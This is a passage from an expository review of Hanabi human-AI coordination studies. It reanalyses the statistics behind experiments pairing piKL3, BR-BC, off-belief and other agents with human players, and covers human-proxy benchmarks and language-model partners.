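The best response from the previous step now serves as the anchor, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the anchor gives one move 50 times the probability of another, the search picks the other only when its simulated score is at least $2 \ln 50 \approx 7.8$ points higher. Small differences between simulated scores, which may just be noise, therefore rarely change the move. But a play that is likely to lose the third life, and with it all the team's points, can easily make that much difference.

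BR-BC uses none of this. It trains with the original clone, pays no penalty and doesn't search.

### Fifty-six players and three partners

For their first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 players, whom they call testers, through Reddit, the Board Game Arena forum, social media advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played with BR-BC, with piKL3 and with a human expert, in random order and without warm-up games. The experts came from a well-known Discord group and had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

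The researchers tried to hide whether a player was a human or an agent. Every player had a random username, and nobody could chat, watch other games or look at replays. The agents also waited before moving, and waited longer when their options were close in value, so that instant replies wouldn't reveal which players were agents.

Testers received a gift card of $40 or $80 for completing their games. The experts' pay depended on the time they spent waiting and playing, not on their scores. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

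The table gives the average score and standard error for each pairing. The testers chose their own skill labels.

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
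| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Human experts did badly with strangers unless the strangers were also experts. With beginners they averaged 9.12 points, over five fewer than either agent. Hu and colleagues point out that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so they can discuss and refine their strategy after games. They add that the standard two-player game isn't especially popular among advanced players. The experts may therefore have had little practice with partners who don't know their conventions.

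Experts averaged 23.14 when paired with each other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) explains that competitive players learn their conventions from a community that publishes and teaches a whole system of them. Two such players can therefore be strangers and still have agreed, in effect, on what their hints mean. Although the conventions are published, a beginner who hasn't learned them has the same problem with an expert's hints that a person has with a self-play agent's.

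The agents learned from Board Game Arena data. Hu and colleagues expect fewer experts on that site because experts tend to play elsewhere, and they suggest this as one reason the agents did relatively well with less experienced testers. They also advertised the experiment on the site's forum, so some testers may have been unusually similar to the players in the training data.

piKL3 averaged 19.29 with the 14 expert testers, 3.85 points less than the human experts did. The standard error of this difference is about 2.2 if the games are independent, so even the experts' apparent lead over piKL3 is uncertain. It may come down to two games. The average and standard error for piKL3 fit two bombouts and twelve games averaging 22.5 points, whereas the figures for pairs of experts leave no room for a single bombout.

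BR-BC averaged 23.19 with the clone but 16.73 with the testers, so an agent's score with a clone can be a poor predictor of its score with people. Part of the drop must come from the range of skill among the testers, since a clone that always makes its most likely move is more consistent than most people. But even with the expert testers alone, BR-BC averaged only 16.93.

### The lead over human experts

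The abstract states that piKL3 "out-performs experts when playing with a group of diverse human players." The lead is $17.18 - 14.54 = 2.64$ points. If the two sets of games are independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.47^2 + 1.28^2} \approx 1.95.$$

piKL3's lead is then only 1.35 standard errors (two-sided p ≈ 0.18), too small to establish that it is a better partner than human experts. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 6.5 points, so the data are compatible with experts being slightly better partners or with piKL3 being much better.

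Every tester played with both partners, though, so a paired analysis would be more suitable. It would compare each person's score with piKL3 to their score with the expert, removing differences in skill that affect both games equally. Hu and colleagues don't report a paired analysis, and their published averages aren't enough to do one.

The averages do show how strongly the paired scores would have to be related. If $r$ is the correlation between a tester's two scores, the standard error becomes

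$$\sqrt{1.47^2 + 1.28^2 - 2r \times 1.47 \times 1.28}.$$

The lead would reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test only if $r$ were at least about 0.55. Testers in the more skilled groups tended to score higher with both partners, but the differences between the group averages account for a correlation of only about 0.12. The rest would have to come from differences between people in the same group. A strong relation there seems unlikely, because the score in a single Hanabi game depends so much on the deck and on whether the team bombs out. A paired analysis would probably narrow the interval a little without changing the conclusion.

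The case for the agents is stronger without the expert testers. For the other 42 players, the averages work out to 11.7 points with a human expert, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. piKL3's lead over the human experts is about 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, which is just significant at the 5% level. But this calculation separates the groups after the scores were known, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a result. It also gives no reason to prefer piKL3 to BR-BC.

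Bombouts explain much of the difference. Given the averages and standard errors, at most 20 of the 56 games with human experts and 13 of the 56 with each agent could have ended with zero points. The true numbers are probably close to these limits, because games that don't bomb out tend to have similar scores. Teams that survived would then have averaged roughly 22 points with any of the three partners. The agents seem to have been better at avoiding the loss of the third life, perhaps because their hints were less likely to lead a stranger into a bad play.

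piKL3 led BR-BC by only 0.45 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, and Hu and colleagues say this difference isn't significant. BR-BC was slightly ahead with beginners and intermediate players. The more elaborate human model may not have helped with these players if its weakest level already plays better than most of them. piKL3's average of 10 with newcomers comes from just two games, one with 20 points and one with none.

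### Repeated games with experts

piKL3's search and its stronger human model might matter more with skilled partners. Hu and colleagues tested this idea by inviting experts to play up to 20 games each, switching between BR-BC and piKL3 after every game. They paid the experts $0.60 per point, or $15 for a perfect game, and again gave zero points for bombing out.

| | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
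| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 25 (22.5%) | 36 (31.9%) |

The totals differ because technical problems cut some games short. Both agents did much better than they had with the expert testers in the first experiment.

The paper gives p-values of 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for perfect games, and calls both results "strongly suggestive". It doesn't name the tests, but the figures are easy to reproduce. For the scores,

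$$z = \frac{22.23 - 21.21}{\sqrt{0.59^2 + 0.52^2}} = \frac{1.02}{0.786} \approx 1.30.$$

If the agents were equally good, a lead at least this large for piKL3 would arise about 9.7% of the time. For the perfect games, 61 of the 224 games were perfect, or 27.2%. Using this rate for both agents gives

$$z = \frac{0.3186 - 0.2252}{\sqrt{0.272 \times 0.728 \left(\frac{1}{111} + \frac{1}{113}\right)}} \approx 1.57,$$

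which corresponds to 5.8%. Both published values therefore match one-sided tests, which count only a lead for piKL3 as evidence against equality. The two-sided values are about 0.19 and 0.12. A one-sided test is defensible here, because Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to do better with experts, but a reader who assumes the more common two-sided test will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The two results also overlap, since perfect games raise the average score.

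Both calculations treat the 224 games as independent, although each expert may have contributed up to 20. Hu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, but there must have been at least 12, because 11 could have played at most 220 games.

It isn't obvious which way this biases the p-values. A strong player raises the scores of both agents, and because everyone alternated between the two, that largely cancels in the comparison. Ignoring it makes the tests too cautious. But experts may also differ in which agent suits them, and playing more games with the same person doesn't average this out. If $k$ experts each play $m$ games with each agent, the variance of the average difference is

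$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{km},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread between one person's games with the same agent and $\sigma_d$ is how much the agents' true difference varies from one expert to the next. Only more experts can shrink the first term. Suppose there were 12 experts and $\sigma_d$ was two points. The first term alone would then contribute an error of 0.58 points, and the total error could rise from 0.79 to nearly 1. Comparing the agents separately for each expert would settle the matter, but the paper gives only the pooled figures.

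These experts also knew which agent they were playing with, unlike the testers in the first experiment. They could learn each agent's habits and adapt to them separately, so only their earliest games resembled play between strangers. Someone who came to think one agent was better might also have trusted its hints more. Such effects could matter when the difference is one point. Hu and colleagues don't report whether scores rose over the 20 games, which would have shown how much the experts adapted.

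They defend the size of the difference by noting that points become harder to gain near the maximum of 25. In their training runs, improving an agent from 20 to 21 points takes about as much time and data as getting it to 20. A one-point lead at this level would therefore be worth having, but it is uncertain whether piKL3 has one, because the 95% interval, from about −0.5 to 2.6 points, includes zero.

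### Missing versions, ratings and rivals

piKL3 differs from BR-BC in its human model, its penalty and its search. If it is the better partner, any one of these could be responsible. An ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time, would help separate them. Hu and colleagues write that they couldn't collect enough games for this because of their budget and the work involved in running experiments with people.

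The penalty would have been the most useful component to test alone, because it is meant to stop the agent from exploiting the clone. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) also used a penalty with weight $\lambda$ to train its Hanabi agents, and it made this kind of comparison by training baseline agents with the same settings but with $\lambda = 0$. Training a version of piKL3 this way would have required no new method, though testing it would have required more players.

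Neither experiment collected people's opinions of their partners. Siu and colleagues found that people can score well with a partner they dislike, so piKL3's scores don't show whether people liked playing with it. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, participants filled in questionnaires after every two games with the same partner. The 56 testers could have done something similar. They could also have guessed which partner was human, since they didn't know who their partners were. If the penalty makes an agent's play look more natural, ratings might show an improvement too small to detect in the scores.

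The comparison also includes no other-play or off-belief agent. Hu and colleagues argue that including such methods would be unfair, because most earlier methods for Hanabi use no human data and score about seven points less with a human clone than piKL3 and BR-BC do.

For someone choosing a partner for people, the comparison between off-belief learning and BR-BC matters most, though it would be unfair as a contest between training algorithms because only BR-BC learns from human games. The seven-point gap was measured with the same clone that BR-BC trained with. When BR-BC played with real strangers, its average fell by 6.5 points. An off-belief agent has never trained with the clone and so hasn't learned to exploit its quirks. It might therefore lose less when people take the clone's place, but it might also remain far behind. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* later included both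 off-belief learning and BR-BC among its baselines, but their partners there were again models of human players.

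## Eight kinds of agent rated by 241 players

In 2022, Meta AI wrote that many Hanabi players found off-belief agents intuitive to play with, but it gave no ratings. In a larger follow-up to their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues collected ratings of eight kinds of agent from 241 people. People rated the off-belief agents among the best partners and the other-play agent lower.

The researchers also wanted to know whether an agent's play with other programs could predict how people would rate it. This part of the study is weaker than its 241 participants suggest, because the predictions rest on only eight agents.

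### The eight agents

Three of the agents used off-belief learning. The level 1 agent took hints almost literally, and the level 2 and level 4 agents inferred more from them. Two others, one trained with other-play and one with a method called Any-Play, also had an auxiliary prediction task. SmartBot and HolmesBot were hand-written, and RandomBot chose its moves at random. Participants played with one version of each kind. Siu and colleagues left out piKL3 because its model wasn't public, so none of the eight had trained on records of human games.

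Any-Play (Lucas and Allen, 2022) prepares an agent to play with strangers by giving it practice with many conventions, whereas other-play and off-belief learning rule conventions out. Training involves two partners. The specializer receives a label at the start of a game and learns a different style of play for each label. The accommodator doesn't see the label, so it has to work out the style from the specializer's moves and learn a good response to it.

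A bonus keeps the styles distinct. In DIAYN, the earlier method that Any-Play adapts, the bonus for a style $z$ in state $s$ is

$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is how often the style comes up and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that an observer gives it after seeing the state. With four equally common styles, an observer who can only guess gives the right one a probability of 0.25, and the bonus is zero. If the observer is 90% sure of the right style, the bonus is $\ln(0.9/0.25) \approx 1.28$. The specializer therefore gains by playing in ways that the observer can tell apart. The styles still come from the training process, so they may not include anything like human play.

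Lucas and Allen designed Any-Play partly in response to Siu and colleagues' 2021 study, in which people disliked the other-play agent. They took this as a sign that an agent's cross-play score with partners trained by its own method is a poor predictor of how it will do with people, so they proposed testing agents with partners trained by other methods. Any-Play did best on that test, and the 2025 study could check whether people also rated it best.

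### Four games with each of two partners

Siu and colleagues recruited participants through the subject pool of MIT's Behavioral Research Lab and university mailing lists. The participants watched a video about the rules and answered questions about sample positions, and the researchers screened out people who got too many wrong. Of the 245 who finished, four lost their scores because of server problems.

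Each person played four games with one agent and then four with another. The agents and their order were chosen at random, and participants knew them only as the "first bot" and "second bot". The first game with each agent was for practice, and the analysis used the other three. Participants received $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score in the non-practice games.

Each person rated two agents, so the study has 482 sets of ratings, or about 60 per agent. The number varied because some agents were added late, and the other-play agent had the fewest partners. The agents added late also played with later participants, so a change in who signed up could have affected the comparison.

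This group had much less experience than the participants in the 2021 study. Many rated their familiarity with Hanabi 1, the lowest rating, and only 93 of the 241 rated it 4 or higher. Siu and colleagues call these 93 proficient to expert. That label is generous, because their earlier study counted people who rated their experience at 5 as novices.

After four games with an agent, participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating. These six covered teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the player and agent understood each other, and likely future performance. (The paper gives the rating's range as 0 to 35, although six seven-point answers span 36 points.) At the end, participants compared their two agents on seven questions, including which one they preferred and which one they trusted more.

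### Off-belief agents near the top

The paper plots the teamwork ratings and the scores with people but doesn't print an average for each agent. According to its text, RandomBot was rated lowest, the other-play and Any-Play agents had low ratings, SmartBot's ratings were comparable to other-play's, and the off-belief agents had some of the highest. Teams with off-belief agents also scored more points than teams with the other-play or Any-Play agent. The analysis uses only the combined rating, so the paper doesn't show whether people found the off-belief agents more predictable or just trusted them more.

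Siu and colleagues say this helps settle a question from 2021 by showing that people can prefer a learned agent to a hand-written one. The off-belief agents are also the first in these experiments to earn high ratings without human data or hand-written strategy. But in the text they report no test of any off-belief agent against SmartBot. There were also few direct comparisons, since eight agents form 28 pairs and, on average, fewer than nine players compared each pair.

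Siu and colleagues say that the comparable ratings for SmartBot and other-play largely support the 2021 finding, but in 2021 only the scores were similar, and participants clearly preferred SmartBot. A likely reason for the difference is that the two groups had different levels of experience. In 2021, it was mainly experienced players who rated other-play lower after each game, so a group with many beginners should rate the two agents similarly. The familiarity question would allow an analysis by experience, but Siu and colleagues leave that for later work, so it isn't known whether experienced players liked the off-belief agents as much as beginners did.

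### Grounded level 1 against the higher levels

Of the agents in these experiments, level 1 comes closest to testing grounded play with people. Siu and colleagues describe all three off-belief agents as a cluster of highly preferred bots, so people rated level 1 above the other-play agent. They do not report any difference between the ratings of level 1 and those of levels 2 and 4. Level 1 also seems to have done better than SmartBot, but without published averages it is hard to say by how much.

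The study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the levels, such as level 4 being two points better or worse than level 1. The paper's correlations and slopes imply that teamwork ratings had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. With 60 ratings per agent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two agents would extend about 2.5 points in each direction.

Agents at different levels do play differently. Fukushima and colleagues applied their comparison of expected and actual failures to games between off-belief agents. Based on literal information alone, 7.8% of the cards that level-1 agents played should have failed, and about 6.2% did. At level 5, 24.1% should have failed, but only about 2.4% did. Higher-level agents make more plays that look risky from the literal information, and these succeed because the agents have learned what their partners' hints imply.

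Human pairs do this too. In 425 games from the website hanab.live, Fukushima and colleagues found that people's plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal facts. On the same turns, the card that looked safest on those facts would have failed 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the card people chose. The site's players can use published conventions, so they probably infer more than most players do.

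A level-1 agent will miss signals that experienced players send, whereas a level-4 agent may infer things that a beginner never meant. Many players in the study were beginners, so reading hints literally may have done the level-1 agent little harm. A test with hanab.live regulars could give different results.

### Measuring an agent without people

In games between agents, Siu and colleagues measured scores, the variety of each agent's moves, and how often it made an obviously good or bad move.

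The scores are for self-play, same-method cross-play and cross-method play. The level-4 off-belief agent averages 24.2 in self-play, but it scores about three points less than the other-play agent when paired with agents from other methods. People rated the off-belief agent higher than the other-play agent and scored more with it. Lucas and Allen suggest that off-belief agents learn a policy that agents from other methods are unlikely to share. They also warn that a cross-method score depends on which agents are in the pool, so researchers can bias it by their choice of partners. An agent that plays well with RandomBot or with another program's private conventions scores higher in such a pool, but it isn't necessarily a better partner for a person.

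Variety is measured with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of an agent's moves that are of type $x$. There are 20 types in a two-player game: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colors or five ranks. An agent that used all 20 equally often would have an entropy of $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$. RandomBot reaches 2.91, the level-2 off-belief agent 2.82 and HolmesBot 2.56. HolmesBot's value corresponds to about 13 equally common moves, and the off-belief agent's to about 17. A second version, action-response entropy, counts the 400 possible pairs of a partner's move and the agent's reply.

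The last group covers moves that look right or wrong based only on literal information. The table shows these rates as shares of an agent's turns, along with action-response entropy.

| Agent | Action-response entropy | Discards a card known to be playable | Plays a card known to be unplayable | Plays a card known to be playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 4.76 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
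| Off-belief, level 2 | 4.74 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 4.73 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Other-play | 4.69 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Any-Play | 4.58 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| SmartBot | 4.64 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| HolmesBot | 4.27 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| RandomBot | 4.11 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

The paper calls the two bad moves "dominated", meaning that a better move is always available. This is true for points scored on the current turn, but not always for the whole game. FireFlower, for instance, sometimes discards a known playable card as a signal, which looks like a waste to a partner who doesn't know the convention.

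These rates also depend on how long games last. RandomBot almost never plays a card known to be unplayable, but only because it loses all its lives before it learns much about its cards. HolmesBot's games are also short.

### Does the score predict the rating?

People tended to give slightly higher ratings after higher-scoring games. With RandomBot excluded, the correlation was 0.203, and ten extra points on the score went with about two more on the teamwork rating. The next table compares this with the measures taken without people. Its intervals are calculated from the published correlations and treat every rating as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

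| Measure | Correlation with rating, RandomBot included | RandomBot excluded | 95% interval, RandomBot excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.350 | 0.203 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Same-method cross-play score | – | 0.234 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Cross-method score | 0.370 | 0.047 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
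| Action-response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 | – |
| Context independence | −0.028 | −0.218 | −0.31 to −0.12 |
| Discards a known playable card | −0.447 | −0.200 | −0.29 to −0.11 |
| Plays a known unplayable card | 0.332 | 0.058 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| Plays a known playable card | 0.421 | 0.166 | 0.07 to 0.26 |

Instantaneous coordination measures how much a move tells you about the partner's next move. Siu and colleagues expected people to like a middling amount of it, so they fitted a curve with a peak instead of a straight line. Context independence measures how closely particular moves go with particular situations, using 500 sampled descriptions of what is happening in a game. (The paper's appendix gives 0.322 instead of 0.233 for action-response entropy, but the published slope fits the lower figure.)

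RandomBot accounts for much of the correlation in the first column. Everyone dislikes it, and it is extreme on most measures, so almost anything that separates it from the other agents will correlate with the ratings. Without it, most of the correlations fall by half or more, and the one for action entropy goes from slightly negative to the highest among the straight-line measures. Siu and colleagues therefore report both versions, but the second column is the relevant one for choosing between serious agents.

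They conclude that measures taken without people can predict ratings as well as the team's score does, or better. Cross-method play does not, since its correlation with ratings, 0.047, is indistinguishable from zero. Discarding known playable cards predicts ratings about as well as the score does (0.200 against 0.203, ignoring the sign). Same-method cross-play predicts them slightly better, but its correlation excludes the hand-written bots, which have no separate training runs to pair up. Action entropy's correlation exceeds the score's by more, about 0.10, but that is only around 1.5 standard errors even if all the ratings are independent.

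The comparison is also biased against the score, because luck weakens the score's correlation with the ratings. Each measure taken without people is an average over many games and is the same for every participant who played with a given agent. The score comes from the few games that one person played, so a bad shuffle lowers it without making the agent a worse partner. Siu and colleagues write that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its rating better than its average score with people does. Their analysis doesn't test this, because it uses each participant's own score rather than the agent's average over all its human partners. That average may well be a good predictor, since the off-belief agents had higher scores and ratings than the other-play and Any-Play agents.

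### Hundreds of ratings, seven agents

The published p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats each of about 480 ratings, or about 410 without RandomBot, as independent evidence. But all ratings of one agent share a single value for each metric, such as action entropy. More ratings of the same agents would measure their popularity more precisely, but wouldn't show whether a new agent with high entropy would also be popular. For that question, the study has seven data points without RandomBot, and only five for same-method cross-play. Even these aren't independent, because three are levels of the same method.

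You can estimate how strong the pattern across agents would have to be. When everyone who rated an agent shares the same value of a measure, the correlation over ratings is

$$r_{\text{ratings}} = r_{\text{agents}} \times \eta,$$

where $r_{\text{agents}}$ is the correlation across the agents' average ratings, weighted by how many people rated each, and $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between agents. The curve for instantaneous coordination can't explain more than that share, so $\eta$ must be at least about 0.33. This puts $r_{\text{agents}}$ at no more than about 0.9 for action entropy, 0.7 for action-response entropy and 0.6 for discarding known playable cards.

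With seven independent agents, a correlation must reach 0.75 to pass an ordinary 5% test. Of these three measures, only action entropy could reach that. Siu and colleagues also corrected strictly for the number of tests by dividing 0.05 by 18, which raises the required correlation to about 0.93, and action entropy falls just short. The correction is sensible, but it accounts for trying many measures, not for having few agents. Instantaneous coordination might still pass, since this calculation doesn't limit its correlation across agents, but a curve with a peak can fit seven points more easily than a line can.

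Removing a single agent can also change a result. The correlation for playing known unplayable cards is 0.332 with all eight agents and 0.058 without RandomBot. When Siu and colleagues also removed HolmesBot, the correlation became −0.155. They call this result significant at p = 0.003, although that is above their threshold of 0.00278. HolmesBot probably has a large influence on the result for action entropy too, because its entropy is far below that of SmartBot, other-play and the off-belief agents.

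The researchers tried putting all the measures into a single model, which would have shown what each adds to the others, but the measures overlap so much that the results were unstable. They used agents from the literature instead of building agents that differed in one respect at a time. Giving the same agent two rates of bad moves would avoid this problem.

### The moves people marked as questionable

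There is better evidence that obvious mistakes bother people. Participants could press a button labeled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", and the researchers deliberately gave no examples of what should count. Of the agents' plays that people flagged, 43% were of cards already known to be unplayable, and 13% of the flagged discards were of cards known to be playable. Both moves are rare in games between agents, so people flagged them far out of proportion to how often they occur.

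This evidence comes from people's reactions to particular moves, so it doesn't depend on comparing a handful of agents. It also shows that counting obvious mistakes misses most of the questionable plays and discards, which were perhaps ignored hints like those that annoyed participants in 2021.

Siu and colleagues estimate that if an agent discards known playable cards on one more turn in a hundred, its teamwork rating drops by about nine points. But excluding RandomBot, the agents' rates range from about zero to 0.5%, so one percentage point is twice that range. The two hand-written bots have the highest rates, and the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them and the learned agents.

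The researchers also suggest that other-play and Any-Play got low ratings partly because they play known unplayable cards relatively often. Both do it on 1.2% of turns, compared with 1.0% for the off-belief agents at levels 2 and 4. An agent takes about 35 turns in a long game, so the difference is about one extra mistake every 14 games, and participants played only four. The explanation could still be right if other-play and Any-Play make this mistake much more often with people than with other agents, but the paper doesn't give those rates for each agent.

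### Later work with people and language models

The experiment in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* included a human partner, which neither of Siu and colleagues' studies did. Its 94 participants, all students, rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a six-point scale. The human averaged 4.1, the agent Piers 3.7, and the Rainbow agent trained with Piers 2.4.

Piers and the human differed by only 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.021), while Rainbow and Piers differed by 1.22. On the item closest to predictability, the human and Piers both averaged 3.7 and Rainbow 2.3. Just before answering, participants learned whether they had played with a person or a machine, so attitudes toward AI could have affected the comparison with the human, but they can't explain the difference between the two agents.

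People found Rainbow uncooperative even though it had trained with Piers, a fairly human-like partner, so training with such a partner evidently isn't enough. An agent can learn to score well with Piers without learning to play like Piers, just as BR-BC may exploit its clone. This result, together with the high ratings for off-belief agents, also suggests that the training method matters more than whether an agent is learned or hand-written.

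Language models are another possible partner. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) found that language models scored poorly at Hanabi even after fine-tuning, though OpenAI's o3-mini did much better. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the 18 to 23 that Ramesh and colleagues give for experienced human players. The models, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how newer ones would play.

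When Ramesh and colleagues paired different language models, the team's score reliably fell between the scores the two models got with their own copies. Agents with private codes, such as ACHA, score much lower with one another than with their own copies. Language models therefore don't seem to rely on private codes, perhaps because they have read human descriptions of the game. That would make them promising partners for strangers, but these tests included no human players.

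## Models of human players as stand-ins for people

Hu and colleagues' test with 56 people produced 56 games per partner, too few to distinguish piKL3's results from BR-BC's. A program that plays like a person could play thousands of games. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, published in 2025, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues offer four such programs, called human proxies, as shared test partners, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They argue that experiments with people are costly and hard to reproduce, and that earlier proxies and their data stayed private, so labs had no common test.

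### A clone improved by self-play

The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on hanab.live. According to Dizdarević and colleagues, all of these games follow the H-Group conventions, a published system that players on the site learn. Under these conventions, a player's next discard is the oldest card that no hint has pointed to. A hint that includes this card may mean "save it", while a hint that leaves it out means that some other card is playable now or soon will be.

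Training starts with behavioral cloning, again with shuffled colors. The clones predict human moves well but often score zero when they play with copies of themselves. The two-player clones did so in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

Each clone then plays with copies of itself and learns to score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to its original play. Training minimizes

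$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BC}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{HP}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called IPPO, $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the clone and $\pi_{\text{HP}}$ is the proxy. The four proxies use values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The paper calls the method HDR-IPPO, for human-data-regularized IPPO.

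HDR-IPPO's penalty resembles piKL's, but with the two policies in reverse order in the divergence. piKL penalizes an agent for making moves that the clone rarely makes, whereas HDR-IPPO penalizes it for neglecting moves that the clone makes often. Suppose the clone makes some move with probability 0.001, and the proxy starts making it 30% of the time, reducing all other moves proportionally. piKL's divergence would be about 1.46, and HDR-IPPO's about 0.35. At the same $\lambda$, HDR-IPPO therefore penalizes a proxy less for adding unusual moves, as long as it keeps the usual ones.

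The extra training raised the two-player proxies' scores with copies of themselves by three and four points, to 22.55 and 22.97. The three-player proxies gained about 15 points and reached 20.88 and 21.21. All four score zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

### Evidence that the proxies play like people

In two-player games held back from training, the proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, and their top four choices included it 95% of the time. Their clones did slightly better on first choices, by three and eight percentage points, so the proxies' much steadier play came with slightly lower accuracy. In three-player games, the proxies matched about 44% of moves, compared with 51% for the clones.

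The best evidence that the penalty matters comes from an ablation in which Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight agents from the same two-player clone, varying only $\lambda$. The table shows results for four of them, each of which played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
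| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of moves. Without the penalty, the agent never scored zero with a copy of itself, but it was only about half as accurate as the clone at predicting moves, and it cooperated badly with the clone. Evidently, self-play soon replaces human conventions with others even when training starts from human play.

Other checks are weaker. The proxies give hints about as often as people do and have similar amounts of information about the cards they play. But two players could match on both averages and still mean different things by the same hint. Dizdarević and colleagues went through one game between proxies move by move and judged that 58 of the 66 moves (88%) followed the H-Group conventions. They describe the mistakes as very human-like, although one proxy failed three turns in a row to play a blue 3 that its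 partner had marked as playable. A single game is little evidence, and they don't give the same figure for people.

No person played with a proxy in any of these checks. Dizdarević and colleagues call such games the ultimate validation and leave them to future work.

### Private proxies and a small public dataset

The public part of the data has 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. To test an agent, entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for one evaluation of 1,000 games per team size. The proxies run on the organizers' server, and the agent receives only what a player would see. The organizers keep the proxies private so that entrants can't train agents with them and exploit their quirks. The small dataset is meant to encourage methods that need little human data.

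Because the proxies are secret, other researchers can't pair them with people to check how human they are. The limit on data also depends partly on the entrants' honesty, since hanab.live records are public. Fukushima and colleagues downloaded the site's 1,500 most recent standard two-player games for their own study.

Neither the public nor the private games are typical of the site. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes the public games as selected by score, with an average of 23.45. A sample of 425 completed games from the same site, chosen without regard to score, averaged 18.52. The private two-player games average 23.09 and their lowest score is 1, so games that bombed out, which count as zero, seem to be missing. The proxies therefore learned from games that mostly went well, with few examples of how people play when they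 misunderstand each other.

The selection seems to affect scores more than it affects conventions. For each situation, Fukushima and Puphal measured how much more often plays succeeded than expected from the literal information. The results for the public games and the unselected sample correlated at 0.97.

### Scores with and without human data

Besides off-belief learning, other-play and BR-BC, Dizdarević and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. It trains one agent to play well with a population of self-play agents, including earlier, weaker versions of each. They trained 36 self-play agents and saved four versions of each, for a total of 144 partners. The method was developed for Overcooked, and this was its first test in Hanabi.

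The table gives average scores with the proxies. "Public" means the 1,858 or 1,221 released games, of which 1,000 were used for training and the rest for choosing between versions.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| BR-BC | Public | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
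| HDR-IPPO | Public | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Behavioral clone | Public | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| BR-BC with all the data | Full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | Full dataset | 22.76 | 20.86 |

With two players, off-belief learning outscores every agent trained on the public games. Its 1.6-point lead over BR-BC is too large to be explained by chance in the games, because even if scores were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 25, an average over 1,000 games would have a standard error below 0.4. But BR-BC beats off-belief learning by about the same margin when its clone learns from the full dataset, so the ranking depends on how much human data is available.

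A thousand human games evidently help a great deal, though not enough for BR-BC to match off-belief learning. BR-BC shares a network design and most training settings with the self-play agent, but scores 9.3 points more with two players and 5.6 more with three. Dizdarević and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods can't use small human datasets effectively is therefore too strong.

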